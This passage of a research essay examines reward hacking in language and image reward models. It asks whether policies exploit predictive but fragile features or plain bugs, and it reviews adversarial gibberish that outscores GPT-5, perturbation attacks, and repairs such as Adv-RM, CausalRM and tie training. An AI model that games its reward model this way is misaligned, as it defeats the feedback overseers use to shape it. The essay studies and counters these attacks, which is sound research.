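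The judges came from different companies, so a shared pretrained network probably doesn't explain the transfer. They may still have learned similar grading tendencies from similar training text, and the preambles may have made some answers better. The judges are also general language models instructed to grade, not networks trained only on people's choices. The result is good evidence that some ways of raising a judge's score work on many judges, but it doesn't isolate the effect of patterns that people can't notice.

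### Image changes that people can't see

Image quality predictors are closely related to image reward models, and researchers have attacked them with changes that people confirmed they couldn't see. In *Perceptual Attacks of No-Reference Image Quality Models with Human-in-the-Loop*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) tested four predictors on twelve photographs. For each attack, they made 32 altered versions of a photograph and had 15 people compare them with the original. They kept the version that changed the predicted quality most, choosing only from those that people failed to distinguish from the original 75% of the time.

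The rank correlation between the attacked predictor's scores and human ratings fell from at least 0.90 to between −0.18 and 0.24 on a set containing the original photographs and the altered copies. When the other predictors scored the altered photographs, the correlation stayed above 0.8 in 43 of 48 tests.

These alterations look like bugs, but the four predictors have little in common, so each may use real patterns that the others can't measure. One relies on hand-designed statistics, another on a learned collection of image patches, and the other two are neural networks of very different sizes. *IOI* (2024) also found low transfer between quality predictors for all eight attacks it tested, and attributes this to differences in the predictors' architectures.

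Invisible changes can carry over from one model to another. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (Ghildyal, 2023) attacked LPIPS, a neural network that measures how similar two images look, by shifting parts of the image by tiny amounts. The altered images could also fool other similarity measures, and the attack transferred better when combined with projected gradient descent. Several networks can therefore share a weakness to changes that people can't see, though the experiment doesn't show whether the shared pattern predicts anything.

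### Scoring one generator with several reward models

For image generators, the usual check is to train on one reward model and score the finished images with others. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) named this "cross-reward generalization". A method that pushes the target score further usually does more damage, so in one comparison Yan and colleagues trained every generator until its aesthetic score was close to 6.0 before looking at the other scores. Their method came first or second on every measure. *VARD* (2025) reports that its method, which includes a KL penalty, kept higher HPSv2 scores than earlier approaches, including ReFL and DRaFT.

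These results suggest that the training method affects how much of a gain carries over, even when the target reward model stays the same. They don't show whether policies exploit predictive features or bugs, because the reward models often measure different things. *Aligning Few-Step Diffusion Models with Dense Reward Difference Learning* (2024) deliberately paired an aesthetic predictor, which ignores the prompt, with ImageReward, which checks whether the image matches it. A generator that makes beautiful images of the wrong subject would score well on the aesthetic predictor and badly on ImageReward without exploiting an error in either.

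Even reward models trained for similar purposes can favour different visual styles. In *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), which trains generators to fill in missing parts of images, PickScore favoured dim lighting, simple compositions and muted colours, unlike HPSv2. This seems to conflict with the overly vivid images that other researchers report after training on PickScore, unless the effect depends on the generator. Averaging the preferences of several reward models gave the best results, probably because their biases partly cancelled out. But a bias that cancels out could still be a real pattern in one dataset, as with the responses that mentioned AI.

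A cleaner test would be to split one preference dataset in half and train a reward model on each half, starting from different pretrained networks. Researchers would then train a generator on one reward model's gradients and measure how much of the gain in that model's scores also appeared in the other's.

### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

The strongest case for bugs comes from text that no person would prefer. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang and colleagues ran two versions of their search against each of two reward models, one based on Llama and one on Qwen. The table shows average scores over 100 prompts and, in brackets, the share of gibberish responses that beat GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

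| Text | Llama-based model | Qwen-based model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 | +8.12 |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | −7.94 |
| Optimised gibberish, first version | +33.64 (97.6%) | +16.86 (97.9%) |
| Optimised gibberish, second version | +43.78 (100%) | +14.81 (92.9%) |

Before optimisation, the text in the second version against the Llama-based model scored −18.15 on average, and only about 1% of responses beat GPT-5's answers. Scrambling the tokens therefore doesn't by itself explain the high scores.

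The search used only the reward models' scores, so it shows that ordinary reinforcement learning could find bugs of this kind, but it doesn't directly show what reward gradients would find. It also had no KL penalty for moving away from normal text, which would make a large difference. The best gibberish scored 26.3 points higher than GPT-5's answers. Suppose a policy starts out giving answers as good as GPT-5's, and the penalty has strength 1 (β = 1 in the earlier formula). The gibberish would become common only if the starting policy already produced it at least once in about 260 billion responses. With a weaker penalty, it could become common from an even rarer start.

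Zhang and colleagues attacked each reward model separately and did not report testing whether gibberish optimised for one also scores highly on the other. Their attacks succeeded against both models, but the two could be vulnerable to different strings.

The gibberish might still contain predictive features. Some of it consists of repeated pieces of code and punctuation, which might be more common in the answers that people prefer. Sun and colleagues could identify which chatbot wrote a text even after shuffling its words, so a text doesn't have to make sense to carry information that a reward model could use. A reward model that learned a small bonus for certain tokens might give a very high score to a text made almost entirely of them.

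The jump in score near the end of the strings is evidence against a simple bonus for each token, which would add up steadily. But the shortened strings also ended in different places, and the last few tokens may affect the score more than the rest. Researchers could test the idea by training a simple reward model on people's choices, using only token counts. If it also scored the gibberish well above random tokens, part of the hack would come from predictive features. Without that test, a bug seems the more likely explanation, because the high-scoring strings look nothing like the answers people choose.

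### A relabelling test for reward models

The preference version of the relabelling experiment, outlined earlier, would answer the question more directly than transfer does. In the simplest form, the experimenter alters every rejected image by the same amount, enough for a reward model to prefer it, and labels it the winner. The experimenter then trains a new reward model on these pairs. The differences people can see in the pairs now point to the wrong winner, so accuracy above 50% on real choices between unaltered images would have to come from predictive patterns in the alterations.

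In the linear example with a visible quality A and a faint texture B, each feature predicts 84% of choices by itself. Suppose the alteration raises B by 10 standard deviations in every rejected image. In the relabelled pairs, the new winner leads on B by 9 standard deviations on average and trails on A by 1. Per standard deviation, the fresh reward model learns a weight of 18 on B and −2 on A, and it predicts 81% of real choices. If the alteration instead raises a direction useless for predicting choices by the same amount, the fresh model learns a weight of 20 on that direction and −2 on both A and B, and it predicts only 42% of real choices.

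The alterations need to be equally large. If the experimenter stopped altering each image as soon as the score flipped, images that looked much worse would get larger alterations. In the linear example, a fresh model trained for long enough could use these differences in size to recover the original model's weights, including the positive weight on A. It would then score above 50% even if the alterations were pure bugs. Repeating the experiment with alterations that fool only one reward model, as Nakkiran did with classifiers, would be a useful control.

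The relabelling test has a big advantage over transfer. Two reward models built on the same pretrained network may share a bug, and the fresh one may learn that bug easily from the altered images. But the bug won't help it predict people's choices between unaltered images, so it can't raise its accuracy above 50%.

A result below 50% would be harder to interpret, since the visible differences might outweigh a real but weak pattern. The experiment is also harder to do with text than with images, because the edits would need to change the score without changing anything readers care about.

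A literature search found no published study that ran this test on a reward model. Bukharin and colleagues also retrained reward models on adversarial outputs, but labelled those outputs as rejected. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) shows that image reward models can learn from imperceptible changes planted in preference data. This makes the test look feasible, but does not show whether ordinary preference data contain such patterns.

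Even a clear positive result would show only that reward models learn these features and that an attacker can exploit them. To find out whether policies trained on reward gradients also exploit them, researchers would have to take the alterations from a trained generator, for example by isolating the fine noise it adds and applying that noise to the rejected images.

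## Repairs as experiments: smoothing and adversarial training

Until someone runs the relabelling test on a reward model, attempts to make reward models harder to hack provide indirect evidence. A non-robust predictive feature helps a reward model predict people's choices, so a repair that removes it should reduce hacking but also lower accuracy somewhat on ordinary comparisons. Removing a bug shouldn't lower accuracy, because a bug doesn't help the model predict anything. Image classifiers can lose a lot of accuracy when repaired, about 10 points on one of Mouton and colleagues' medical datasets.

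### What a change in accuracy can show

The linear example has a visible quality A, a faint texture B that predicts choices equally well, and 1,000 faint directions that predict nothing. Adversarial training cuts the weight on every faint direction by a factor of about 14, whether or not that direction predicts choices. The table shows the resulting accuracy on new comparisons.

| Comparisons used in training | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
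|---|---|---|
| 100 | 72% | 85% |
| 1,000 | 88% | 86% |
| 10,000 | 92% | 86% |
| Unlimited | 92% | 86% |

With unlimited data, losing most of B lowers the reward model's accuracy by 6 points. With 100 comparisons, the model loses just as much of B, but its accuracy rises by 13 points because the repair also shrinks the errors in 1,000 useless weights. A fall in accuracy is therefore evidence that a repair removed something predictive, unless it damaged the model in some other way. A rise suggests that the repair removed bugs, but it may have removed features too.

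Removing a feature can also be free if the feature is redundant, as length may become once a reward model can judge content well.

### Sharpness and the flattened reward

Kim and Sim leave the reward model unchanged and alter how the generator uses its gradient. They define the sharpness of a reward model r as

S = average over images x of [r(x) − min over ‖ε‖ < ρ of r(x + ε)]

Here ε is a change to the image and ρ is its maximum length. They estimate the largest drop with a single step against the gradient, so for small ρ their estimate is about ρ‖∇r(x)‖.

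Kim and Sim trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 using DRaFT and measured sharpness during training. Sharpness had a correlation of −0.802 with the images' PickScore and −0.669 with their ImageReward score. They use these two scores in place of human preference, and conclude that a sharp reward model is a poor guide to what people like.

But PickScore and ImageReward are themselves reward models, and PickScore started from the same pretrained network as HPSv2. If they share a flaw with HPSv2, exploiting it could look like an improvement. The measurements were also taken over the course of training, when anything that tends to rise will correlate negatively with anything that tends to fall.

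In the linear example, features and bugs both raise sharpness. It is 2ρ with A alone, 20ρ with A and B, and 66ρ with A, B and the bugs left by training on 100 comparisons.

To reduce hacking, Kim and Sim replace each image's score with the lowest score nearby, which they call the flattened reward. A training step works as follows:

1. Generate an image and compute the reward gradient.
2. Find the small change to the image, of length ρ, that lowers the score most.
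3. Find the small change to the generator's weights that lowers the score most.
4. Generate the image again with the changed weights, and add the change from step 2.
5. Compute the reward gradient for this worsened image, and use it to update the original weights.

Step 3 is adapted from sharpness-aware minimisation. Crawford and colleagues found that this method removes bugs from classifiers without making fragile features harder to manipulate. They applied it to the classifier's weights, but step 3 acts on the generator's weights, so we can't assume that it has the same effect.

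Flattening a linear reward over nearby images doesn't change the gradient, because the slope is the same everywhere. The texture B and the bugs in the linear example would both remain. The image step can suppress only gains whose slope changes over a distance of about ρ, so it separates rough parts of the reward from smooth ones.

Kim and Sim got the best results with ρ = 0.01. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of that length spread evenly over a 512×512 image moves each value by about 0.001% of its range. Ordinary image files round values much more coarsely, so preference data can hardly contain patterns that fine. Any ripples the image step smooths out at this scale are probably bugs.

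The table shows scores on prompts from the HPSv2 benchmark, with ordinary training listed first and flattening second. AlignProp backpropagates through a random number of the last denoising steps, and DRTune backpropagates through a tenth of the steps, spaced evenly.

| Generator and method | HPSv2.1 (target) | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, original | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
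| DRaFT | 26.87 → 28.28 | 20.67 → 20.91 | 0.126 → 0.191 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 → 32.02 | 20.21 → 21.53 | 0.032 → 0.528 |
| ReFL | 34.95 → 35.81 | 21.96 → 22.13 | 0.794 → 0.932 |
| DRTune | 34.93 → 35.57 | 21.91 → 21.92 | 0.842 → 0.903 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, original | 30.48 | 22.40 | 1.123 |
| ReFL | 31.22 → 31.43 | 22.37 → 22.41 | 1.151 → 1.168 |
| DRTune | 31.31 → 31.86 | 22.33 → 22.41 | 1.162 → 1.212 |

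(The paper's tables disagree on two of the ImageReward values for Stable Diffusion 1.5. These are the ones that fit its text and stated gains.)

Flattening raised every score, but by these measures there was little hacking to repair. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, only AlignProp had lowered PickScore below the original generator's. On Stable Diffusion 3, both methods had lowered it slightly, and flattening brought it back to about where it started.

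The target score also rose, which we wouldn't expect from a repair that only blocked hacks, so some of the benefit may come from better optimisation. With ReFL on Stable Diffusion 1.5, PickScore rose by 0.124 points for every point gained on HPSv2.1 without flattening, and by 0.129 with it. For DRTune the rate fell from 0.120 to 0.114. For DRaFT it more than doubled, from 0.036 to 0.076, but DRaFT had raised the target score much less to begin with.

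Kim and Sim also asked 17 people to compare images. The results favoured flattening, but Kim and Sim say the study was too small for firm conclusions. They didn't measure how much flattening reduces accuracy. Researchers could test this by giving both images in each human comparison their flattened scores and checking how often the preferred image still scores higher.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) applies a related idea to language models. It derives a link between how flat the policy's optimum is and how well the reward model predicts preferences there, and finds that penalising large policy gradients reduces reward hacking. This repair also leaves the reward model unchanged, so it doesn't test whether removing features reduces accuracy.

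### Training on disagreements between reward models

Bukharin and colleagues change the reward model itself. Their method, Adv-RM, has four steps:

1. Train a language model to write responses that the target reward model scores above its average for ordinary responses, and that a second reward model scores as low as possible.
2. Keep the responses on which the two reward models disagree unusually strongly.
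3. Pair each with an ordinary response, label the ordinary one as the winner, add about 1,000 of these pairs to the preference data, and train a new reward model from scratch.
4. Repeat. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

They attacked three leading reward models and had people judge the results. An attack succeeded if people preferred the response that the target model scored lower. For comparison, they tested policies trained on a reward model for three times the training time that gave the best results.

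| Reward model | Adv-RM attacks that succeeded | Over-trained policy | Example of a weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 100% | 20% | Repeating the prompt |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 24% | Gibberish in the middle of long text |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 18% | No punctuation |

The attack is designed to find bugs. If both reward models had learned the texture B, adding B would raise both scores, and the attack's objective penalizes the second score 8 to 12 times as heavily as it rewards the first. Nakkiran's attack on image classifiers avoided shared features in much the same way. In one experiment, the two reward models differed only in the order of their training data, and the attack still succeeded on every test prompt. The high success rates are therefore little evidence about features that reward models share. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss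 responses that all the reward models overrate.

The effect on later training is more informative. With real preference data, policies trained on the repaired reward model stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps as those trained on the ordinary one. The repaired model scored 83.99 on RewardBench and the ordinary one 83.29, a difference that could be due to chance. Removing bugs delayed hacking without visibly reducing accuracy, which is good evidence that bugs contribute to ordinary hacking in text. This result doesn't show what caused the remaining hacking. The over-trained policies often wrote good responses with minor quirks, such as too much formatting, so visible cues probably played a part.

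### Separating causes from other predictors

Two repairs from 2026 are meant to remove features that predict people's choices without causing them. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides the reward model's internal summary of a response into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part. Only the causal part affects the score. A second predictor learns to predict people's choices from the non-causal part, while training changes the summary to make those predictions fail. A penalty limits how much information the causal part can hold, and a decoder has to reconstruct the original summary from both parts.

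The method, called CausalRM, has no direct information about causes. It sorts information by whether that information predicts recorded choices, so the second predictor tends to push a feature like B into the part that affects the score. Only the penalty on the causal part counteracts this.

Even so, CausalRM resisted a predictive cue that researchers planted in the training data. They added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones. The phrase alone then predicts 80% of choices, if we guess at random when both answers or neither has it. On test comparisons where the phrase no longer predicted anything, an ordinary reward model scored 59.2%, compared with 70.6% for one trained on clean data. CausalRM's score fell only from 72.3% to 70.6%. Ignoring the phrase would lower accuracy on comparisons that follow the training pattern, but we can't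 measure that loss with these test sets.

On unaltered data, CausalRM was more accurate than the ordinary reward model on average, but less accurate on MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems (58.4% compared with 60.2%). Yet the policy trained with CausalRM solved 56.1% of these problems, compared with 50.1% for the policy trained with the ordinary reward model. The feature explanation predicts this combination of lower accuracy and a better policy, though this is only one benchmark. InfoRM, an earlier method that limits information without dividing the summary, also lost accuracy on mathematics, but its policy did far worse. A fall in accuracy therefore does not guarantee that a repair removed the features that matter.

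### Training on ties

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, add pairs of equally good responses that differ only in spurious features to the training data, and pick each winner at random. These ties train the model not to use the spurious features to predict the winner. In the simplest case of their theory, if a quarter of the training pairs are ties whose spurious features have five times the usual variance, the weight on those features falls to at most 37.5% of its original value.

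The experiment used made-up hotel recommendations. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while features such as lobby size and building age only correlated with quality. Standard training gave 92.25% accuracy on ordinary comparisons, but 64.20% when those correlations reversed. Training with ties gave 92.40% on ordinary comparisons and 86.70% on reversed ones.

Accuracy on ordinary comparisons doesn't fall, largely because of the design. The theory assumes that spurious features don't affect preferences once the causal features are fixed, so they can't improve the predictions of a model that uses the causal features properly. Moya and colleagues show that training can still give spurious features weight, either because they differ on average between winners and losers or because they correlate with causal features. These two effects cancel exactly if the features are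 normally distributed and choices follow the Bradley-Terry model using only the causal ones. But if a faint texture is a proxy for something the reward model can't measure, such as well-drawn hands, removing it should reduce accuracy.

The hotel experiment also included a language model trained directly on comparisons with direct preference optimization (DPO), without a separate reward model. The experiment shows less reliance on misleading cues, but doesn't test whether a policy can still hack a repaired reward model.

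### Comparing the costs

The table compares each repair with ordinary training. The accuracies come from different benchmarks, so only the changes within a row are comparable.

| Repair | Accuracy on ordinary comparisons | Other effect |
|---|---|---|
| Flattened reward | Not measured | Higher scores from other reward models |
| Adv-RM | 83.3% → 84.0% | Two to three times as many steps before the policy fell below its starting quality |
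| CausalRM, dialogue | 70.6% → 72.3% | Language-model judge preferred its policy 54.8% of the time and the ordinary one 12.1% |
| CausalRM, mathematics | 67.9% → 70.1% | Policy's correct answers: 67.8% → 74.0% |
| InfoRM, mathematics | 67.9% → 66.1% | Policy's correct answers: 67.8% → 48.0% |
| Ties, hotels | 92.3% → 92.4% | Accuracy with reversed correlations: 64.2% → 86.7% |

Most repairs don't reduce accuracy, which at first sight favours the bug explanation over the feature explanation. Adv-RM is the strongest evidence for bugs, because it targeted them and delayed hacking. CausalRM's higher average accuracy also suggests that it removed bugs, but it could have removed features too, as in the linear example. Its result on MATH is weak evidence for features. InfoRM supports neither explanation, and the hotel experiment can't distinguish between them because its spurious features were redundant.

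Other repairs also reportedly cause little or no drop in ordinary performance, but the reasons for this limit what the results can show. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, apply the adversarial training used on image classifiers to text. They perturb the numerical representations of tokens, swap tokens using gradients, and insert irrelevant sentences. This training reduced hacking and improved ordinary performance. But they chose training strengths that lowered the loss on held-out data, which largely ruled out a drop in accuracy in advance. Image classifiers, by contrast, become less accurate when researchers train them against perturbations of a fixed size.

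*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that a regularised reward model beat leading models of similar size by more than 5% on complex preference prediction. The models also differed in their data and base models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of regularisation.

*HARVE* (2026) finds directions in the network's internal representations that separate good responses from hacked ones, and removes those directions from the final-layer weights that produce the score. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* suppresses the autoencoder features that its altered inputs activate most. Both report that ordinary performance is preserved, as it was when Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on rewritten pairs. But neither selects features by how well they predict people's choices. Features that stand out in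 constructed hacks may contribute little to ordinary comparisons, in which case removing them would barely reduce ordinary performance even if they were predictive.

### Using invisible changes as ties

Tie training could provide a better test for image reward models. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) found that the most useful ties tend to be those the model scores most unequally. Training on 500 such ties gave 92.1% accuracy on the hotel task with reversed correlations, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. In a second task, where safe answers usually contained more emojis during training and fewer in the test, the accuracies were 68.4% and 59.3%.

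A reply in the discussion of *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* accepts that ties can't take a model beyond the best judgement of quality available to the people who build the ties. This limit matters less for invisible changes to images, because if people can't tell two versions apart, and choose each equally often when they have to pick one, the versions are a tie even if nobody knows how the change affects the reward model.

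An experimenter could follow the reward gradient to find an invisible change that greatly raises an image's score, then add the original and altered images to the training data as a tie. Doing this for many images should reduce the reward model's reliance on both non-robust features and bugs. As a control, the experimenter would train another reward model on ties whose changes raise only one reward model's score, which should remove mainly bugs. If the first repair reduced accuracy on held-out comparisons from the original dataset more than the control did, that would be evidence of non-robust predictive features. The experimenter could then train a generator on each repaired model and have people judge the images, to test whether removing those features also reduces hacking.
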